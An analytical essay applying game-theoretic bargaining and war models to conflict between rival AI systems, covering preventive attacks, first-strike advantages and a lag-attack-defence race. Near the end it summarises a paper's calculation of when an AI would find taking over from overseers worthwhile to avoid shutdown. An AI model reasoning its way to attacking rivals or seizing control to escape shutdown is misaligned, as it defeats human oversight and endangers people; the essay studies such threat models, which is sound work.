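A side that expects to lose power by becoming productive may choose not to. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work by Gonzalez (2005) showing that a side could reject a better production technology even if it were free. They mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but which did not come into general use until the eleventh. Similarly, an AI system facing a hostile rival might choose to be a mediocre chip designer and a good attacker, even though both systems would be richer if it specialised in chips.

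### Weapons, productive technologies and vital inputs

A specialised technology's effect on a conflict depends on what it does. It may be a weapon, produce something useful that the other side can't make as well, or supply an input that the other side's weapon needs to keep working.

| What one side specialises in | Its chance of winning | Value of peace | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Rises | No direct change | May fall for the owner |
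| A productive technology the other side needs | May fall, because fighting costs it more output | Rises | Rises for both if war would destroy the technology |
| An input to the other side's weapon | Rises if the war outlasts the other side's stocks | Rises only if the input has peaceful uses | Rises for the weapon's owner |

A weapon shifts the bargaining range in its owner's favour and may reduce the owner's losses from fighting, but it does not increase the total that the two sides have to divide.

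A productive technology gives the two sides more to divide but also more to fight over. In the fixed-prize model, effort is proportional to the prize, so two equal sides that each spend 0.25 on a prize of 1 would each spend 0.375 on a prize of 1.5. There is evidence for this effect in human conflicts. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite Dube and Vargas (2013), who found that a 137% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality in Colombia.

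When one side controls an input that the other's weapon needs, the outcome of a war depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the holder's weapon needs specialised chips that only the rival makes, and the holder has six months' supply. While the chips last, m is 9 and the holder's chance of winning, p, is 0.9. Once they run out, m falls to 1 and p to 0.5. If the holder thinks a war has a 50% chance of outlasting its supply, its overall chance of winning is 0.7. With a fighting cost of 0.05, the least it would accept in a settlement falls from 0.85 to 0.65. The rival gains 0.2 in bargaining power without having a weapon of its own. But the holder also has more to gain from being able to win quickly or capture the chip factory intact.

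One asset can belong in more than one row of the table. For example, if advanced chips ran both systems' scientific research as well as the holder's weapon, the rival's chip factory would add to the value of peace and also limit the holder's military strength.

### What a winner would capture and what it would destroy

How much a productive technology discourages war depends on what happens to it if its owner loses. Suppose the disputed resources are worth 1 and peace adds another 0.5 because the holder's and the rival's technologies work better together. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

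If the loser's technology disappears with it, the extra 0.5 from combining the two technologies is lost too. War then leaves 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in total and peace gives 1.5, so peace is worth 0.6 more. If the winner can copy the loser's technology, war leaves 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and peace is worth only 0.1 more. The two technologies complement each other equally well in both cases.

The difference matters for the rival's terms. Suppose p is 0.9 and the two sides split the gains from avoiding war equally.

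| If the rival loses a war | Holder's fighting value | Rival's fighting value | Holder's share of 1.5 | Rival's share of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its technology disappears | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| The holder can copy it | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

When technologies can be copied, the rival expects more from fighting, since it too might win, but it gets less than half as much from peace. It therefore has a reason to make its technology hard to capture, for example by storing its most valuable designs in a form it could erase. The holder has a reason to prevent this.

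A larger gain from peace also lets the two sides disagree more about p and still settle. If the loser's technology would disappear, a settlement remains possible even when the holder's estimate of p is 0.6 higher than the rival's. If the winner could copy it, a gap of more than about 0.07 rules out every settlement.

The winner of a war may never need to arm again, which can outweigh the gain from peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this with two equally strong sides over two periods. The loser of a war in the first period is out of the contest for good, so the winner spends nothing on arms in the second. If d is 1 and both periods matter equally, the sides prefer war whenever it would leave more than 80% of the prize intact. In the example above, war would leave 0.9 out of 1.5, or 60%, if the loser's technology disappeared, and 1.4 out of 1.5, or 93%, if the winner could copy it. Two equal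 AI systems in this model would settle in the first case and fight in the second, even with full information about each other. The comparison is rough, because the model treats all destruction as a single fraction of the prize.

Peace can be worth more than war even if fighting destroys nothing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of a country that wins territory whose people have fled, and so has too much land for its labour force while the loser has too little. Similarly, two AI systems might dispute a stock of chips when each has engineering skill that the other cannot take. Let the stock of chips and each system's skill equal 1, and let output be the square root of chips times skill. If the systems divide the chips equally, each produces about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If one takes all the chips, it produces 1 and the other produces nothing.

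### Whether AI technology would survive its owner

Economists built these models for people, firms and states, and the models don't show which case AI systems would resemble. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model doesn't either, because its only quantities are lengths of time. Only informal arguments are available about one AI system capturing another's technology.

Software looks like the easiest part to take. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and copying the file costs far less than training the model did. On this basis, a winner could expect to keep most of the loser's capabilities. In that case, peace is worth only 0.1 more than war.

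A copy of the loser might still be hard to use. It would have the goals that the two systems had fought over, so the winner would be running an opponent. The winner would have to extract the copy's skills without its goals, or supervise it closely enough that its goals did not matter. It is uncertain whether an advanced AI system could do either reliably. The loser might also delete the copy before the winner reached it.

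Physical technology is harder to copy, and fighting puts at risk what the winner needs to use it. To run a captured chip factory, the winner needs undamaged machines and suppliers that keep delivering materials and spare parts. It also needs know-how that may exist only in the heads of human engineers or in the learned behaviour of the AI system that ran the plant.

Evidence about states is mixed on how easily rivals can imitate advances in AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* argues that if commercial companies keep driving AI progress, military uses will spread quickly and leaders will find it hard to stay ahead. But technology from purely military research is generally harder to imitate, and the price of computing power could limit the most advanced systems to the richest companies and countries. The article is about imitation by human organisations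 in peacetime, so we can only guess from it what one AI system could take from another in a war.

The most plausible case for AI systems is probably a mixture. Suppose 0.3 of the extra 0.5 comes from software the winner could copy and 0.2 from a factory the war would wreck. Peace is then worth 0.3 more than war. If AI systems get better at reconstructing each other's engineering, this advantage will fall towards 0.1.

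### How long dependence protects the weaker side

A rival that cannot win a war may hope to be safe because the holder of the technology needs it. But the holder will need it only once the two systems have specialised and started to trade, and fear of conflict may prevent that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two sides that can either work together on a valuable product, which each must then defend against the other, or work alone on an inferior one that is safe from seizure. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources. With secure property, cooperation would give each side 100. If they have to arm and d is 1, each spends half its resources on weapons and gets only 50. If each could get 60 by working alone, they don't trade, although trade could have made both much richer. Even if working alone would give less than 50, neither side can start to trade unless the other does too.

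Trade may also strengthen an opponent. Skaperdas and Vaidya discuss the political scientist Gowa's argument that trade makes a potential adversary richer, and that the adversary can spend its gains on arms. They also describe a model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) in which the smaller of two countries gains relatively more from trade and arms more heavily than its size would suggest. If the other country is large enough, it responds by cutting off all trade. A holder far bigger than its rival might also cut off trade, losing access to the rival's technology but keeping the rival weak.

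Other models are more favourable to trade. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020) show that two similar enemy countries can arm less if they trade directly with each other than if both trade only with a friendly third country. Direct trade gives each side something to lose. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found, using theory and data, that multilateral trade tends to make peace less likely. This would make sense if a country with other suppliers has less to fear from losing any one of them. Similarly, a holder that could buy chips from several AI systems would have less reason to spare the one it was in conflict with.

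The rival can threaten to stop supplying the holder, but carrying out the threat may provoke an attack. As long as the holder receives the rival's chips, it has a reason to leave the rival alone. Once the supply stops, the holder has already lost that benefit of peace, and seizing the rival's chip factory may be its only way to restore the supply. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite research by Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2018) on how sanctions on vital natural resources can lead to war.

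The holder can also use peacetime to end its dependence on the rival's technology. Suppose that technology would disappear in a war, and the rival can therefore expect 0.35 from a settlement, as in the table above. If the holder develops a substitute that works equally well, it no longer loses the extra 0.5 by destroying the rival, and its fighting value rises from 0.85 to 1.30. If the rival still needs the holder's technology and could not copy it, the rival's fighting value stays at 0.05. Together they would get 1.35 from fighting and 1.5 from peace. An equal split of the difference leaves the rival about 0.13, nearly two-thirds less than before, even though the balance of military power, p, has not changed.

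The rival can try to slow this down. It could sell finished chips but keep the designs to itself, or improve its products so fast that the holder's substitutes are always out of date. Both methods are harder if the holder is good at research, as a system that leads in a tipping technology may well be. Stockpiles also weaken the rival's position. In the earlier example, a holder with enough chips to last through any likely war could count on p = 0.9 instead of 0.7, and it could build that stockpile while trading normally.

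A rival that sees the holder becoming self-sufficient knows it will be offered worse terms later, so it may prefer to fight while the holder still depends on it.

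## Why a coming shift in power can make the rival attack now

A side that expects worse terms later may still prefer to wait if the holder of the technology concedes enough in the meantime. The holder has good reason to do so when its technology is nearly ready, because an attack now would catch it while it is weak. Sometimes, however, the rival would attack even if the holder offered everything it has.

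### The calculation in two rounds

Suppose the disputed resources yield a prize of 1 in each of two rounds, and both systems value the rounds equally. If they fight in round one, the winner takes the prize in both rounds. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. The holder would win with probability 0.4 now and 0.95 in round two, when its technology will work. If they don't fight in round one, the holder makes a final offer in round two, and the rival either accepts it or fights for that round's prize. Both systems know all of this. Fearon analysed the same problem with infinitely many rounds.

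The calculation starts with round two, the last round, in which the rival would expect 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 from fighting. Since the rival would gain nothing by refusing, the holder can demand the whole prize. The rival should therefore expect to get nothing in round two, whatever the two systems agree today.

If the rival fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning both prizes, so it expects 2 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.15. If it waits, it can get at most all of the first prize and nothing afterwards, which is 1.00. It therefore attacks, and the holder expects 2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.75.

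Both would do better with a 60:40 split in each round, which would give the rival 1.2 and the holder 0.8 in total. But the holder would then have to accept 0.4 in round two, when it could take 1. It may sincerely want to promise this today to avoid an attack, but it will want to break the promise once the technology works. The split therefore needs an enforcement device, such as those covered in a later section.

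A less powerful technology would make peace possible again. If the holder's later chance of winning is 0.8, the rival can expect 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 from fighting in round two, so the holder must leave it that much of the second prize. If the rival also gets all of the first prize, its total is 1.15, the same as from attacking. If the later chance is below 0.8, the holder can make waiting better for the rival than attacking. Peace is also better for the holder, which at 0.8 gives up the first prize but keeps 0.85 of the second, more than the 0.75 it expects from war.

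The threshold of 0.8 is twice the holder's present chance of winning. For any later p up to 0.95, the rival in this model attacks if the holder's chance will more than double. The rival's cost of fighting does not affect the threshold, because it reduces the value of attacking now and the value of a later settlement by the same amount.

Fearon points out that the rival has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in round two unless it got decent terms, the holder would have to give it a share. With a later p of 0.95, the holder expects 0.9 from fighting in round two and would give up at most 0.1, so the rival could get at most 1.10 in total and would still attack. With a later p of 0.85, the commitment would raise the rival's maximum total from 1.10 to 1.20, which is enough to prevent the attack.

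### Why the same technology can bring surrender or war

The table compares three cases that differ only in when the technology works. The last figure in each row accounts for what the holder could get by fighting.

| When the technology works | Holder's p in rounds one and two | Rival's value from attacking now | Most the rival can expect from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
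| Already | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| From round two | 0.4, 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

The rival launches a preventive attack when the technology is about to work, because it is still the stronger side and will concede if it waits until the technology works. When the technology already works, the rival concedes and would accept as little as 0.05 over both rounds.

The rival in this model attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, a motive Fearon emphasises for declining sides, and not because it fears that the holder will attack it. In round two, the holder can take the disputed resources and leave the rival to decide whether fighting is worthwhile. A holder that reliably followed a rule against starting wars could therefore still provoke a preventive attack. To reassure the rival, it would have to limit its demands as well as its use of force.

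Greater openness would not solve the problem, because the two systems already agree about their present and future strength. If they could inspect each other's code, the rival might only become more certain that it was about to lose power. Powell makes a similar point about Britain in 1939. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood Hitler's aims, which made them less willing to accommodate him.

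### How large the shift has to be

The two-round example puts the rival at a disadvantage because the holder makes the final offer. Powell's condition is instead based on the most the rising side could credibly promise under any bargaining procedure. The holder can always fight in round two and expect 0.9, so a promise to accept less isn't credible. The rival can therefore expect at most the first prize plus 0.1 of the second, or 1.10 in total, which is still less than the 1.15 it expects from attacking. With this higher limit on what the rival can get, a later p of 0.9 or less would be enough for peace.

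Powell's condition for war is that the shift in power is larger than the loss that peace would avoid. In the example, the holder's fighting value rises by 0.15, from 0.75 now to 0.90 in round two, even though it will then have only one prize left to win. The two sides would lose a total of 0.10 in a war now. Since the shift is larger than that loss, they fight.

Two rounds also make peace look easier than it may be, because the holder can hand over half of everything in round one. When the future is long, one round's prize is small compared with what the rival stands to lose. For patient sides and an endless series of rounds, Powell's condition becomes

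(rise in p) × (fraction of the prize that survives a war) > (fraction that a war destroys).

The war in the example destroys 5% of the resources (0.1 out of 2). With an endless future, a rise in the holder's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.46 would then be enough to cause an attack. A rise to 0.95 would cause an attack unless a war would destroy more than about 35% of the resources.

A long future can also lead a weak side to attack. In the two-round example, the rival attacks only if it is more likely than not to win. In the endless version, a rival with a 20% chance of winning would attack if it expected that chance to fall to 5%. Impatience makes an attack less likely. In the two-round example, a rival that values round two at less than 75% of round one would take the first prize and wait, even if the holder's chance of winning, p, were about to reach 0.95. It is unknown how much weight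 advanced AI systems would give the distant future, but those that planned furthest ahead would have the strongest reason to attack early.

A shift in power inside one side can have the same effect. Powell describes a state whose ruling faction is more likely to stay in power after winning a war than after a settlement. The AI equivalent, which is conjecture, could be a rival system whose developers are more likely to keep it in control after a victory than after a settlement. Suppose the rival's side has a 60% chance of winning a single-round war that destroys 5% of the prize. Whoever controls that side afterwards gets 80% of its share, and the party out of power gets the rest. If the system has a 50% chance of staying in control after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory, it will demand at least 84% of the prize. The holder of the technology would rather fight than give up more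 than 62%, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

### Bargaining over the technology itself

So far the two systems have bargained only over resources and treated the change in power as fixed, but they could also bargain over the technology. Fearon accepts that a rising side can gain by giving away or limiting its new strength, because this may save it from an attack. Clifton likewise suggests that a side could promise not to become much more powerful, or compensate its opponent for a weaker bargaining position.

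In the two-round example, the holder would do better by limiting its own technology. Without a limit, the rival attacks and the holder expects 0.75. If the holder can reliably keep its later chance of winning at or below 0.8, it can give the rival the 1.15 that the rival would get from attacking and keep 0.85. A stricter limit doesn't change the holder's total. If its later chance of winning is 0.5, for example, the rival can count on 0.45 in round two and needs only 0.70 in round one, so the holder still gets 0.85.

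The rising side could also share its strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of compensation as this kind of sharing. A state that gained territory was expected to let other powers make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack. An AI system with the new technology could give its rival the same weapon, a defence against it or some of the computing hardware it runs on.

But a limit must still hold in round two, when the holder would like to remove it. A promise to stop research is no more reliable than a promise to share the prize. Fearon's solution works only if a side can reliably transfer the sources of its power. Chips that the rival has moved to its own data centre would meet this condition better than a design that the holder claims to have deleted, since the holder could have kept a copy. Sharing the technology is also hard to reverse, because the holder cannot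 make the rival forget what it has learned. But if the technology gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, sharing it could create another danger, which the next section covers.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different exchange between states. The side that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. In the model, such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards for leading are high, its success depends on how far apart the two sides are. For two AI systems, the shared discoveries would have to provide benefits that the holder could not take back once its weapon worked. In the example, the rival would need at least 0.15 of these benefits in round two.

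### Paying early or slowing down

The holder might try to give the rival more in advance. In the example it has already offered the whole first prize, so the rival needs another 0.15 from resources that are not in dispute. The holder would gain from this transfer, since it would end up with 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 instead of the 0.75 it expects from war. But the rival would have to use up what it received before the technology arrived, because the holder could demand back assets such as power stations or data centres in round two.

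Delaying the technology does not by itself prevent war. Suppose there are three rounds and the holder postpones its technology until the last one. The rival can accept a good offer in round one, but in round two it faces the choice it would have faced in round one without the delay, and it attacks.

A gradual rise in the holder's power makes a peaceful deal easier. Suppose the holder's chance of winning is 0.4 in round one, 0.55 in round two and 0.95 in round three. The rival expects 3 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.75 from attacking at the start, but only 2 × 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.85 from attacking in round two. The holder can give it 0.90 of the first prize, 0.85 of the second and none of the third, which adds up to the 1.75 it expects from attacking at the start. The rival doesn't gain by attacking in round two, because its strength has fallen and its share of the second prize matches what it would expect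 from a war. The holder keeps 1.25 over the three rounds, compared with 1.15 from fighting at the start.

A holder that wants to avoid an attack could therefore put weaker versions of its technology into use during development, so that power shifts in small steps. This may be impossible if the technology works only once it is complete. The holder also has to stick to the gradual schedule, and the rival has to be able to check that it does.

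### Whether the threat of attack would stop development

Another objection is that the holder chooses whether to develop the technology. If developing it would provoke an attack, the holder can decide not to. In the example, it would get 0.8 from a 60:40 split in both rounds and only 0.75 from a war. As long as the rival can see any development and credibly threaten to attack in response, the holder should not develop the technology and there should be no war.

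The threat of attack is a much weaker deterrent if the holder can work in secret. Suppose the rival gets 60% of the prize in each round and the holder gets 40%, so the holder gets 0.8 over two rounds if it doesn't develop the technology. If it develops the technology unnoticed, it gets 0.4 in round one and 1 in round two, for a total of 1.4. If the rival notices in time and attacks, the holder's total is 0.75. The holder therefore gains on average by trying unless the rival has at least about a 92% chance of detecting the work.

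Secrecy can also cause a war when the holder is developing nothing. Under the 60:40 split, the rival expects 1.2 in total if the holder is not developing the technology, but only 0.6 if the technology appears in round two. Attacking is worth 1.15, so the rival prefers to attack once it thinks the holder is more than about 8% likely to be developing the technology. A holder that is developing nothing could prevent the attack by offering better terms in round one, but it would be giving up part of its share because of a suspicion it could not disprove.

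How easily a rival can observe AI development depends on what the development requires. The rival could probably see a very large new data centre being built, but an improved algorithm might leave no outward sign. Deterrence also depends on the holder being able to avoid the technology without giving up much else. If a weapon would emerge from general research that the holder needs for its ordinary work, the rival would have to threaten an attack over all of that research, and stopping it might harm the holder more than a war would. A later section covers technologies that one side can hide or that may not work.

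### Concessions that weaken the side that makes them

Bargaining can itself shift power, because the chips and factories being bargained over are also a source of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which both sides would have preferred to avoid.

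A side in this position should resist the first demand only in some cases, according to a 1996 model by Fearon that Powell describes in detail. In the model, one side repeatedly demands a new division of territory, and its chance of winning a war depends on how much it already holds. If small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, the two never fight, because each demand is just small enough that the other side prefers accepting it to fighting.

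Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, and each starts with half. Each round is worth 90% as much as the one before, and the rival would lose the equivalent of one full round's prize by going to war. The holder can then take 1% of the total resources every round. After forty rounds it controls 90% of them. The rival now expects to gain nothing from fighting, so the holder takes the rest at once. The rival has lost everything, though at no point would it have done better to fight.

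War becomes possible if a single concession causes a sudden jump in strength. The concession might be a mountain pass for states, or a chip factory that the tipping technology needs for AI systems. In the 1996 model, a jump of any size can cause a war if both sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction of all future benefits, a larger jump is needed to guarantee a war. The jump must be at least about 0.05 if war destroys 5% of the benefits, and 0.25 if it destroys 20%.

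Powell considers such large jumps in power implausible for territory, but they are easier to imagine with a tipping technology. Whether the systems could avoid the jump depends on what they are trading. They could transfer computing capacity a few chips at a time, so that power shifted gradually. But if a factory works only as a whole, the rival must either keep it or give it up all at once.

### Keeping up or rushing an untested technology

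The rival could also try to prevent the shift by strengthening itself. If it can build defences that keep the holder's chance of winning at 0.4, the two systems can go on sharing the prize. Powell points out that a side may prefer war if deterring its opponent indefinitely would be more expensive than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953 when he considered the future cost of deterring the Soviet Union. In the two-round example, the two sides would together lose 0.10 by fighting, so peace is better for both only if the defences cost less than that.

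The rival might instead be developing the same technology and be tempted to use it before it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states in a technology race. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. Using the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that both states would suffer. Enmity in the model is how bad losing the race is compared with the disaster.

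Stafford and colleagues find that a trailing state rushes if enmity is high and an early version of its technology has a reasonable chance of working. If enmity is moderate or the technology is too weak, the state waits unless it catches up. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the rival is certain to lose if it waits, while its untested technology has a 30% chance of winning the race and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Rushing is better if losing is more than a quarter as bad as the disaster. If the chance of winning is only 5%, losing has to be about two-thirds as bad as the disaster.

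The holder may then rush as well, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. Partial improvements in safety can make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, they can settle into an equilibrium in which neither uses the technology while one of them is behind. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk.

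Stafford and colleagues assume that the disaster is worse than losing. But in the two-round example, the rival will get nothing in round two anyway, so it would not mind an accident that destroyed the second prize. Suppose it rushes a technology that has a 40% chance of keeping the holder's p at 0.4 and a 5% chance of causing such an accident. If the holder gives the rival the whole first prize, the rival expects 1 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 1.22, more than the 1.15 it expects from attacking. It therefore puts off the attack and takes the gamble, and the holder bears the whole risk of the accident. If the holder offers 0.95 of the first prize instead, both do better than by fighting. Once the chance of an accident exceeds 10%, the expected loss is greater than the loss from a war, so no division of the first prize can make both prefer the gamble.

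Sharing the technology could reduce both dangers. It would make the coming shift in power smaller, and Stafford and colleagues find that the risk of disaster falls if the state that is behind catches up, provided that enmity is high and that state is already capable enough to gamble. But sharing could be harmful if the rival was too far behind to gamble, because it might make the rival just capable enough to think a gamble worthwhile.

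## Speed, head starts and the advantage of striking first

War can also break out when neither side expects to become stronger. If whoever attacks first is more likely to win, each system may attack because it can't rely on the other to wait. Political scientists call this a preemptive attack, as distinct from the preventive attack discussed above. AI systems might act so fast that attacking first would give a very large advantage, though nobody has measured how large.

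### When no division is safe from a surprise attack

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The holder would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.4 if the rival did. It therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a surprise attack and will leave the rival alone only if it gets at least that much of the prize. The rival would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first, so it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a surprise attack and needs at least that much. Together they need 1.1, so no division of the prize would keep both from attacking.

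Fearon derived the general condition. A stable division exists only if

(holder's p when it strikes first) − (holder's p when the rival strikes first) ≤ h + r.

In the example, the gap is 0.3 and the combined loss from fighting is 0.2, so no division is stable. Many divisions would still be better for both systems than a war. The table shows the payoffs if they agree on 0.55 for the holder and 0.45 for the rival, with the holder's listed first.

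| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Holder waits | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.50 |
| Holder attacks | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.35 |

Each system does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each ends up 0.1 worse off than under the agreement.

Powell (2006) treats the advantage of striking first as another case of a sudden shift in power. A holder that makes an offer instead of attacking gives the rival a chance to strike first, which lowers the holder's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4. Powell assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize whoever wins. With a gap of 0.3, no division of the prize can prevent war unless fighting would destroy at least about 23% of it.

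Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead victim can't carry out a threat to retaliate. An AI system with backup copies might survive a surprise attack and retaliate, but only if it also had hardware that the attacker had not captured or destroyed.

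Other kinds of offensive advantage are less dangerous. Suppose the holder's chance of winning is 0.55 whoever attacks, but the attacker loses only 0.02 while the defender loses 0.18. To prefer peace, the holder then needs at least 0.53 of the prize and the rival at least 0.43, which leaves a narrow range of stable divisions. Some range remains as long as attackers lose something. Fearon adds that weapons which make total victory or total defeat more likely can even discourage war between states that care mainly about survival. For example, if a system values resources at the square root of its share, a stalemate that leaves it half the prize is worth 0.71 to it, while a war with equal chances of gaining everything and losing everything is worth 0.5.

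Sharing a tipping technology to prevent a preventive attack can fail when striking first brings an advantage. Suppose that while only the holder has the technology, it wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.7 if the rival does. If each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, any division that gives the holder between 0.7 and 0.8 of the prize is stable. If the holder gives the rival the same weapon, each might win with probability 0.8 by striking first. Each would then need at least 0.7 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and no division can give both sides that much. Sharing a defence against the weapon instead would avoid this problem.

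### Smaller advantages and false alarms

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet their countries had been at peace with the same military technology before July. Even then, leaders worried about the advantage only late in the crisis, and striking first had political disadvantages. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* likewise concludes that the advantage rarely outweighs the losses that war causes.

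This reassurance may not carry over to AI systems. It depends on fighting causing large losses relative to the stakes, and an AI system might lose very little. If each side lost only 0.01 of the value at stake, no division would be stable when the first-strike advantage was above 0.02.

Smaller advantages still make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose the holder's chance of winning is 0.62 if it strikes first and 0.48 if the rival does, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. Stable shares for the holder run from 0.52 to 0.58, a range of 0.06 instead of the 0.2 available when striking first gives no advantage. If the holder rates its chances more than 0.06 higher than the rival rates them, no division satisfies both.

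A division inside this range can also fail if a system fears that the other will attack. With a 0.55 to 0.45 split, each system loses 0.03 by attacking an opponent that would have waited. But if the opponent is about to attack, a system gains 0.07 by attacking at the same time instead of waiting. It should therefore attack if it thinks its opponent is more than 30% likely to attack. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Fearon thinks that if coordination were the only problem, two states could easily solve it by talking.

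Talking helps less if neither side can trust its information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is about states, warns that miscalculation could be especially likely in a crisis if policymakers had to process huge amounts of AI-generated data quickly. Third parties could also use AI to spread false information. Two AI systems might process the data faster, but they would have less time to correct a false alarm if attacks took minutes.

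### A race between attack and defence

The examples so far assume that either side could strike first. If one system is well ahead in development, the other may never get the chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their Lag-Attack-Defense model for this situation. They call the system that is ahead the leader and the other the laggard. The leader corresponds to the holder, since its head start could decide the conflict.

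Each system first goes through a takeoff period, which ends when it can pursue its own goals and plan an attack or a defence. The basic model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both, so its length doesn't affect the result. Three other lengths of time do:

- Attack time is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs to put a defence in place.
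- Lag time is how far the laggard is behind the leader.

An attack permanently disables an undefended opponent, but a completed defence stops it. The leader can therefore disable the laggard if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

If the laggard attacks while the leader is building a defence, the attack succeeds only if lag time plus attack time is less than defence time. The following cases use invented numbers of days.

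| Lag, attack and defence times | Leader attacks, laggard defends | Laggard attacks, leader defends |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 5, 10 | Succeeds (5 < 70) | Fails (65 > 10) |
| 2, 5, 10 | Succeeds (5 < 12) | Succeeds (7 < 10) |
| 2, 10, 5 | Fails (10 > 7) | Fails (12 > 5) |

If the lag is long, only the leader can win by attacking. If the lag is short and defence is slow, either system can defeat an opponent that chooses to defend, which is the gunslingers' problem. If the lag is short and defence is quick, both can protect themselves.

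Nobody knows these times for future AI systems, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible orderings. In one example, they suppose that the lag will probably last months, while attack and defence will take days. The leader is certain to win if the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, and they give these orderings a combined probability of 0.92. The leader might also win some of the remaining cases, in which the attack takes longest, so its chance of winning is at least 0.92.

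The inputs are illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on one of them, the lag. Orderings in which the lag is the longest of the three account for 0.90 of the 0.92. The figure therefore mostly reflects the assumption that the leader has a head start of months and needs only days to attack.

In another of their examples, the leader has about a 0.3% chance of success. The times are normally distributed, with averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence. If the average lag rises to 30 and everything else stays the same, the leader's chance rises to about 75%. A disagreement about the lag can therefore lead to very different forecasts.

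Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw some evidence about attack and defence times from cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 security flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker uses. Defence becomes effective when the defender can find nearly all the flaws, so heavy investment may eventually favour the defender. The lag would tend to be shorter if more groups are developing similar systems, and could be longer if progress comes in large, sudden jumps.

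### Whether the leader would attack

A leader that can probably win may still prefer peace. In the expected-utility version of the model, it compares the value of peace with the value of an attack that might fail. Let q be its chance of success. It attacks if

q × (value of victory) + (1 − q) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader, peace 0.6 and a failed attack 0.5. The leader attacks if it has more than a 20% chance of success. If its opponent could retaliate so severely that a failed attack was worth 0, the leader would need more than a 60% chance.

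Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that victory is worth far more than peace, and that a failed attack is only somewhat worse than not attacking. They conclude that potential attackers will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or a loss of trade. This conclusion depends heavily on the value of peace. The leader would not attack even with a 92% chance of success if its goals were so nearly satisfied that peace was worth 0.95 and a failed attack 0.

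The laggard loses everything if the leader attacks and it has no defence, so a failed defence leaves it no worse off. It should defend itself even if the defence will probably fail, as long as preparing it takes few resources. Allowing both systems to choose freely between attack and defence changes little in the analysis. The laggard rarely attacks, because preparing an attack would leave it undefended against a leader that can strike sooner.

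Peace is worth less to a system that might be disabled while it waits. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper, calculates this effect for an AI and its human overseers. Suppose the overseers have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down in each period, and the AI values each period at 99% of the one before. A takeover is then worthwhile if the AI loses less than about 49 periods' worth of reward by carrying it out. The calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and the paper leaves conflicts between several AI systems to future work. A leader that feared a laggard's later attack would face a similar trade-off, but it could also build a defence.

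### Doubt about who is ahead

A system may not know whether it is the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this doubt makes attacking less attractive. A system that might be behind is less likely to succeed if it attacks and more likely to be attacked itself, so it has more reason to build a defence.

The size of this effect depends on whether a system that is behind could defend itself successfully. Suppose a system expects its opponent to attack. It values victory at 1, survival alongside its opponent at v and destruction at 0. If it is ahead, it can win by attacking first or survive for certain by defending. If it is behind, it will be destroyed if it attacks but has some chance of surviving if it defends.

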